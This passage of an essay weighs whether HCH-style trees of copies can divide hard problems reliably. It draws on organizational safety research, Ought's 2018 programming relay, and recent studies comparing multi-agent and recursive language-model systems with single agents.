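The FAA runs the air traffic control system every day, but spent decades failing to replace its software. Comparing the two jobs is useful because the agency's politics and budget pressures affected both. Controllers were repeating a familiar task with a settled division of labor. The people replacing the software were doing an unfamiliar task without a settled division of labor, and their requirements kept changing.

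Scott Sagan, a political scientist, doubted that such organizations were as safe as they seemed. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he examined the American military's handling of nuclear weapons, which had never led to an accidental nuclear explosion, and found a long series of close calls. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

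Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents are inevitable when parts of a system interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to intervene. He also thought organizations have reasons to play down near misses, so their records look better than they should. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had described how some unusual organizations work and had never promised that these would not fail. But they had chosen organizations with good records, so their sample has the problem Denrell found in studies of successful firms.

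In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. The accident supports Sagan's view. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had already come dangerously close near that airport 85 times in just over three years. The FAA had the data but had not acted on it.

Sagan later argued that adding guards can make a site less secure, partly because each guard relies on the others. This could happen even among workers with a common aim. A copy who knows that a hundred others will check an answer may read it less carefully, and she has good reason to expect the others to do the same.

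### Four conditions for dividing work reliably

Wentworth, though sceptical of HCH, agrees that people divide some work very well. His simplest example is a production line. Another is a competitive market in interchangeable goods, where a baker who buys flour needs to know its grade and price but not how the farmer grew the wheat. He is also more hopeful about factoring mathematics than about factoring anything that involves the real world. But he argues that these successes don't show that people can divide problems in general.

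What the reliable cases have in common suggests four conditions:

1. People have done nearly the same task many times.
2. They already know where to divide it.
3. Somebody can check the result quickly and without much argument.
4. The goal stays the same while they work.

Solar farms, vaccination and air traffic control meet all four conditions. Nuclear waste storage fails the first because few countries have tried it, and the third because a store has to work for thousands of years.

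These conditions are a hypothesis, since they come from cases whose results were already known. A researcher could test the hypothesis by scoring projects on these conditions before work starts and then seeing which projects succeed. They are conditions for succeeding reliably, and people sometimes succeed without them, as the Manhattan Project did without meeting either of the first two.

The known ways of dividing work, even those that now seem obvious, may have taken decades of trial and error and serious mistakes to find. As Ansar and Flyvbjerg recount, the shipping container remained a niche product for most of the late 1950s and the 1960s, but now carries most of the world's trade in manufactured goods. The United States created the FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in airspace where nobody was keeping them apart. In a market, firms that divide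 their work badly tend to close, and others copy the ones that remain.

HCH would start with many of these divisions, because the person in it would know about them. For a new problem, it could try millions of divisions in parallel, but the workers would need some way to recognize the good ones. The third condition is therefore the most important for HCH, because with a reliable check it could search for a division it lacks.

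### Three questions for an HCH tree

Long calculations are the best example of a problem that organizations solve reliably. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous mathematical tables by hand. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group worked out the starting values, and 60 to 80 people with little mathematical training did the rest by adding and subtracting.

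A table of squares shows how this can work. The first five squares are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and the gaps between them are 3, 5, 7 and 9. Each gap is 2 more than the last, so the next gap is 11 and the next square is 25 + 11 = 36. Someone who can add but not multiply could continue the table indefinitely.

An HCH tree could divide the work in the same way, because the interface is just a few numbers and a second worker can check every sum. All four conditions hold. But HCH is least useful for this question, since an ordinary computer can do the calculation.

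Software design meets some of the conditions. Suppose a hospital asks an HCH tree to design an appointment booking system. Programmers have built many booking systems and know how to separate the calendar, the login page and the reminders. Workers can also run tests if the tree has access to a computer. But they may still make conflicting assumptions. One might give every appointment a single doctor, while another allows for operations, which need a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a free theatre.

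The tests can't show whether the design suits the hospital. Only its nurses and receptionists can judge that, and they may change their minds once they use the system. The tree could send its questions back to the hospital and wait, but if nobody answers them, adding more copies won't help. I expect HCH to do well on the standard parts of the system and much less well on the parts specific to that hospital.

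Of the three kinds of problem, organizations solve open conceptual questions least reliably. One such question is what knowledge is. Many philosophers used to accept that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples. In a simpler counterexample, a woman looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief about the time is true and she has good reason for it, but most people would say she doesn't know what time it is.

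HCH could do well at finding counterexamples to a definition of knowledge. A worker can understand the stopped clock example in a minute, and if enough workers propose cases, one of them might think of it. But philosophers have looked for a better definition for more than sixty years and still don't agree on one. They have no settled way to divide the problem, and some have concluded that knowledge can't be defined in simpler terms at all, which would change the goal.

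A tree of copies could probably refute many bad definitions, and a user might find a list of them useful. But a definition that no copy has refuted could still have a flaw that one person's copies all miss.

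## Tests of divided work with people and language models

Researchers have also tested divided work directly, with workers who had no budget or job to protect. Ought ran the best-known test on people in 2018. Most of the newer evidence comes from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Several copies of one model can each work on part of a task with only a little information, which is much closer to HCH than a railway or a payroll system.

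### Ten minutes each on a mathematics problem

In Ought's experiment, a programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then handed notes and code to someone new to the problem. The relay continued until one of the programmers computed the right answer. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on iterated amplification, had suggested the idea. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

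In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 volunteers started 40 problems between September and November 2018 and solved four. They count every problem that anyone started, so the 10 percent success rate includes the failures.

They estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so individuals given the same time might have solved many of the problems. The relay took an average of 12 hours of work per solution, between 8 and 36 times the estimate for one person. That comparison is unfair to the relay, because the 12 hours include time spent on the 36 problems that players never finished. Fifteen of the 40 problems had five players or fewer, so each of those got at most 50 minutes of work.

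Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than people working alone, since they had not rigorously compared the two. Goldhaber later said the result wasn't very informative, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused it.

In one relay, on a problem called Prize Strings, players built quickly on one another's work and had the answer after three turns. Thirteen attempts at another problem produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001, which counted as unsolved. The longest relay had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. Their program had a mistake in one line that was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the problem and the program, and the ten minutes each player had were not enough for that.

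One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading it. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Steven Byrnes's engineering teams faced the same trouble on a larger scale.

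### What people expected beforehand

John Wentworth heard about the relay from a participant, who put the time limit at about five minutes. According to the participant, the shared notes were mostly useless and players kept repeating one another's work. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched the official write-up. Both accounts describe messy notes, but at least one solution, the one to Prize Strings, was cumulative. If a lone player did produce the other three solutions, they don't count as successes for dividing the work.

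Before anyone played, Rohin Shah wrote down a prediction about a harder puzzle, on cubes whose digits can be rearranged to make other cubes. Shlegeris was 75 percent confident of solving it alone in five hours. Shah expected a relay to take more than 50 times as long, or over 250 hours of work by 1,500 people. His intuition was that they would never solve it unless one of them was an expert who could do it in under ten minutes. He added that this was too pessimistic because it left out clever strategies that players might develop, though he expected these to take a long time.

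He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible. But he could imagine the fifth player ignoring the first four and working out the answer, much as Wentworth's informant described. The experiment did not test the figure of 50, because Ought used problems that should take one person 90 minutes at most.

Shah correctly predicted the general result and remained fairly hopeful about HCH, while Wentworth regarded the same result as support for his scepticism. If both had given a 90 percent chance to a poor result, seeing one would be no reason to favour either view. An experiment to decide between their views would need to include the conditions Shah thinks matter, such as workers who have practised a good protocol. Shah has since said that he would have been significantly more optimistic if turns had lasted 30 minutes, even on somewhat harder problems.

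### How a relay differs from a tree

A relay player sees the full problem, all the notes and all the code, and can change any of it, while a worker in an HCH tree sees only her sub-question. The relay is easier in this respect, because nobody has to decide in advance what the next person needs to know.

But a relay player also has to deal with everything that earlier players left behind. Someone who lists three promising approaches never finds out which one worked, because her turn is over. In HCH, she could ask a separate copy to investigate each approach and choose one based on their short reports. So a relay tests whether a stranger can take over a half-finished job, while a tree tests whether people can write sub-questions that make sense on their own and whether the answers are enough to continue with.

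Suppose a tree had written the program with the one-line mistake. A worker could ask a separate copy to check each function against a short description of what it should do, and a copy with ten minutes might well find the mistake. However, somebody would first have to write accurate descriptions. If the mistake were in a description, the copies would check the program against the wrong standard.

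In 2019, Ought moved on to trees of sub-tasks, using software called Mosaic that showed each participant only one sub-task. In a related experiment, Ought wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. The participants could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones by finding implausible steps. This is modest evidence that people can check reasoning in pieces, which is easier than producing it.

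The relay's volunteers were also strangers with little practice, and most worked on only a few problems. By the end they had begun to invent a protocol, using square brackets and crossed-out text to show their successors what to read. Goldhaber learned to start by deciding what each part of a strategy should return to the person who asked for it. HCH's designers could build such habits into its protocol.

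### Teams of language models against a single one

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 recorded runs of seven popular systems in which several language models share a task. The systems failed between 41 and 86.7 percent of the time. The researchers identified 14 kinds of failure, none of which requires workers with conflicting interests. These fall into three groups: poorly specified tasks, poor coordination between the models, and inadequate checking.

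The failure rates are hard to interpret because the seven systems worked on different tasks. If a team fails 60 percent of the time, dividing the work helped only if a single model would have failed more often on the same tasks. Cemri and colleagues did note that teams' gains over single models are often minimal on popular tests.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks and tools to single agents and to small teams of agents. An agent here is a language model that works in steps and can use tools such as web search. The researchers tested nine models and four ways of organizing a team. In the design most like HCH, a coordinator splits up the task among workers that communicate only with the coordinator. The table shows the average share of tasks that agents completed successfully.

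| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Best of the four team designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Computer administration | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 35% |

Across all tasks and designs, teams scored 0.3 percent lower than single agents on average, but results varied widely by task. A coordinator and workers reduced the failure rate from 65 to 37 percent in financial analysis but raised it from 43 to 72 percent in the video game Minecraft.

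In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. A typical Minecraft task was to make a wall from six diorite blocks. A single agent could look up the recipe, arrange the blocks and make the wall in three steps. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took no time to find and every agent could already see the inventory.

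Kim and colleagues' teams had to divide every task, whereas someone in HCH who could make the wall herself would have no reason to ask for help. The Minecraft result therefore partly measures the effect of needless division. It is still a warning, because HCH works well only if its workers recognize when to stop dividing tasks.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. This would favor HCH, whose users would mostly ask questions that one person can't answer. But with only six kinds of task, it is hard to tell whether the results are explained by this threshold or by how easily the tasks divide. Financial analysis is below the threshold and divides easily, while Minecraft planning is above it and does not. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and stronger models would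 pass 45 percent on more of these tasks.

The study reports all 260 combinations of task, model and design, so readers can see the failures as well as the successes. The last column of the table slightly overstates how well teams did, because it picks the best of four designs after the results are known. Some differences are also tiny. Kim and colleagues tried each design 160 times on software tasks (20 tasks with eight models), and the gap between one agent and the best team was about two attempts.

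### What counts as an equal budget

A team should do better than one agent if it can use more resources, so a fair test has to control how much each uses. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, but their teams still used 58 to 515 percent more tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes) than single agents did. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that single agents took 7.2 turns on average and teams with a coordinator took 27.7. It proposes a stricter test, in which messages between agents count towards a fixed token limit and a trial ends when that limit is reached.

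The teams' extra token use may explain part of the gain in financial analysis. It makes the loss in Minecraft look worse, because the teams failed more often despite it. But each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone, so the Minecraft teams may have failed because no agent could keep track of the whole task. HCH's workers would have the same limitation, and adding more workers would not remove it.

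A developer with a fixed budget can also give one agent more time instead of adding others. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) analyses this choice mathematically, and the answer depends partly on how quickly a single agent improves with more computation. Suppose an agent makes errors on 20 percent of tasks and its error rate is proportional to *x*^−*β*, where *x* is its budget. If *β* is 0.5, a budget 100 times as large reduces the error rate to 2 percent. If *β* is 0.1, the rate only falls to about 13 percent. A team of 100 agents is much more likely to beat the single agent in the second case.

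HCH does not have this choice, because each worker's time is fixed. A tree could therefore be useful to a person with 15 minutes, even if one person with a month would do the task better. But a developer who can let a model think for longer will want to know whether dividing the task works better than longer thinking, and a comparison with a single short attempt does not answer this.

Efficiency measures can be misleading for larger teams too. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studies agents that build web applications together, and defines the best team size as the one that uses the fewest tokens per agent. By this measure, ten agents that use 100,000 tokens each are more efficient than two that use 200,000 each, although the larger team uses 1 million tokens in total, compared with 400,000 for the smaller one. The measure also doesn't show whether either team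 built a working application.

### A million steps without a mistake

The most striking success of divided work by language models is on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2^*D*^ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. Single models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

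*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that completed more than a million moves correctly. Each agent works out only one move and the resulting position. MAKER asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other. It also discards answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because an agent that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too.

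Suppose that an agent chooses the right move with probability *p*, and that all its mistakes are the same wrong move. Voting then selects the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If *p* is 0.99, a system without voting should make its first mistake after about 100 moves. With a required lead of three votes, it has about a 34 percent chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves correctly. With a lead of four, the chance is about 99 percent. Checking every step can therefore keep small error rates from compounding over a long task, and it requires only a few extra calls per move.

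However, MAKER's task was unusually well suited to divided work. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the steps are already defined, and they treat finding a good division as a separate open problem. All the next agent needs to know about the earlier moves is the position of the 20 disks, whereas a relay player had to read pages of notes. A computer can check whether a move is legal, and votes are easy to count because agents that agree give identical answers.

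Above all, people already know an algorithm that solves the puzzle, and a programmer can write it in a few lines. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this but say they wanted to test whether language models can carry out very long processes. That is a reasonable aim, and MAKER shows that they can. MAKER is a modern version of de Prony's work on mathematical tables, and it meets all the conditions under which organizations divide work reliably. But it is not evidence that a tree could find the steps for a problem nobody has solved.

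The comparison with single models also allows MAKER more calls. MAKER makes at least *k* calls for each move, or more than 3 million in total if *k* is three. An HCH tree could make that many calls, but someone choosing between methods would want to know how well a single model performs when it can also restart, check its work and keep the current position in a file.

One perfect run shows only that success is possible. In the example where each run has a 34 percent chance of success, researchers who started three runs would have about a 71 percent chance of seeing at least one perfect run. Anyone judging reliability needs to know how many full runs the researchers started.

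### Models that choose how to divide a task

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested something closer to HCH, because their model chooses how to divide the work. The main model receives only the length of a long text and a short opening passage. It then writes a program that can search the full text, cut it into pieces and send questions about the pieces to helpers. If the researchers allow it, the helpers can do the same with helpers of their own.

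The main model was GPT-5, and the helpers were the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table gives scores out of 100. The most useful comparison is with the column for no helpers, where the model can write programs but has to do all the reading itself.

| Task | GPT-5 reading the text directly | No helpers | One layer of helpers | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research in 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
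| Questions about computer code | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| Labelling and counting entries | 44 | 36 | 56 | 57 | 58 |
| Comparing pairs of entries | 0.1 | 44 | 58 | 66 | 76 |

In the first two rows, most of the improvement comes from letting the model write programs. The documents in the first row were too long for GPT-5 to read at once, so its score of zero mainly reflects this limit. Helpers made little difference there. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, adding a layer of helpers lowered the score on questions about code from 66 to 56.

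The last two rows are evidence that dividing the work helps. One layer of helpers raised the score for labelling from 36 to 56, while the average cost per task rose only from 37 to 43 cents. For comparing pairs, the score rose from 44 to 58 and the cost fell from 69 to 33 cents, so extra spending can't explain the gains. However, Zhang and colleagues tested pairs with only 20 questions, so the further rise from 66 to 76 could depend on a few of them.

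These tasks divide well. To count the entries in a long list that are about places, the main model can ask a helper to label each entry and have the program add up the labels. A list of 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs, too many for one model to consider in turn, but a program can compare them once the helpers have labelled the entries. The main model has to find this division, which MAKER's agents do not have to do. But the division is nearly the same every time, and each helper needs to know only what to look for. The business owner who needs a contract has a harder job, because she does not know what her lawyer needs to be told.

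Workers who are free to divide a task can also divide it too much. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. It reports that models overthought, asked redundant sub-questions, stopped following the required format and used enormous numbers of tokens. The token use would not be a problem for HCH, but a worker who keeps asking unnecessary questions may run out of time before she combines the answers.

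The design in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) is even closer to HCH. A copy of the model works on a sub-problem in a separate context, may call further copies, and returns only its answer to the copy that called it. This keeps irrelevant material out of every copy's context. However, a copy can report an unexpected problem only by including a warning in its answer, as the Los Alamos worker who measured the plutonium would have had to do.

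### Counting the problems that remained unsolved

Tests of this kind usually report a score on a fixed set of tasks, so their results include the failures. Announcements of discoveries often omit failures, but OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 is an exception. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had produced solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

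The model therefore made at least some progress on about 9 percent of the problems. The rate for complete solutions is lower because the 372 include partial progress and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error.

A low success rate can still include remarkable results. Simon Willison (2026) quotes Jake Boggan, who had spent thousands of hours, on and off over 24 years, on Barnette's conjecture, a problem about networks. Boggan found it listed as problem 180 and was sad to hear that it was solved. But for a user who wants one particular answer, the 9 percent success rate matters more than the best result on the list.

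Even this figure may not apply to the questions people would ask HCH. Mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely, and they can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. Questions about policy or the safety of an AI system often have neither advantage.

The 9 percent is also a success rate per problem attempted, so it doesn't measure how much dividing problems helps. A single model might have solved the same 372 without dividing any of them, or a tree of copies might have solved twice as many. To find out, researchers could give one model the same 4,000 problems twice, with the same total computation each time, and let it consult copies of itself only the second time.
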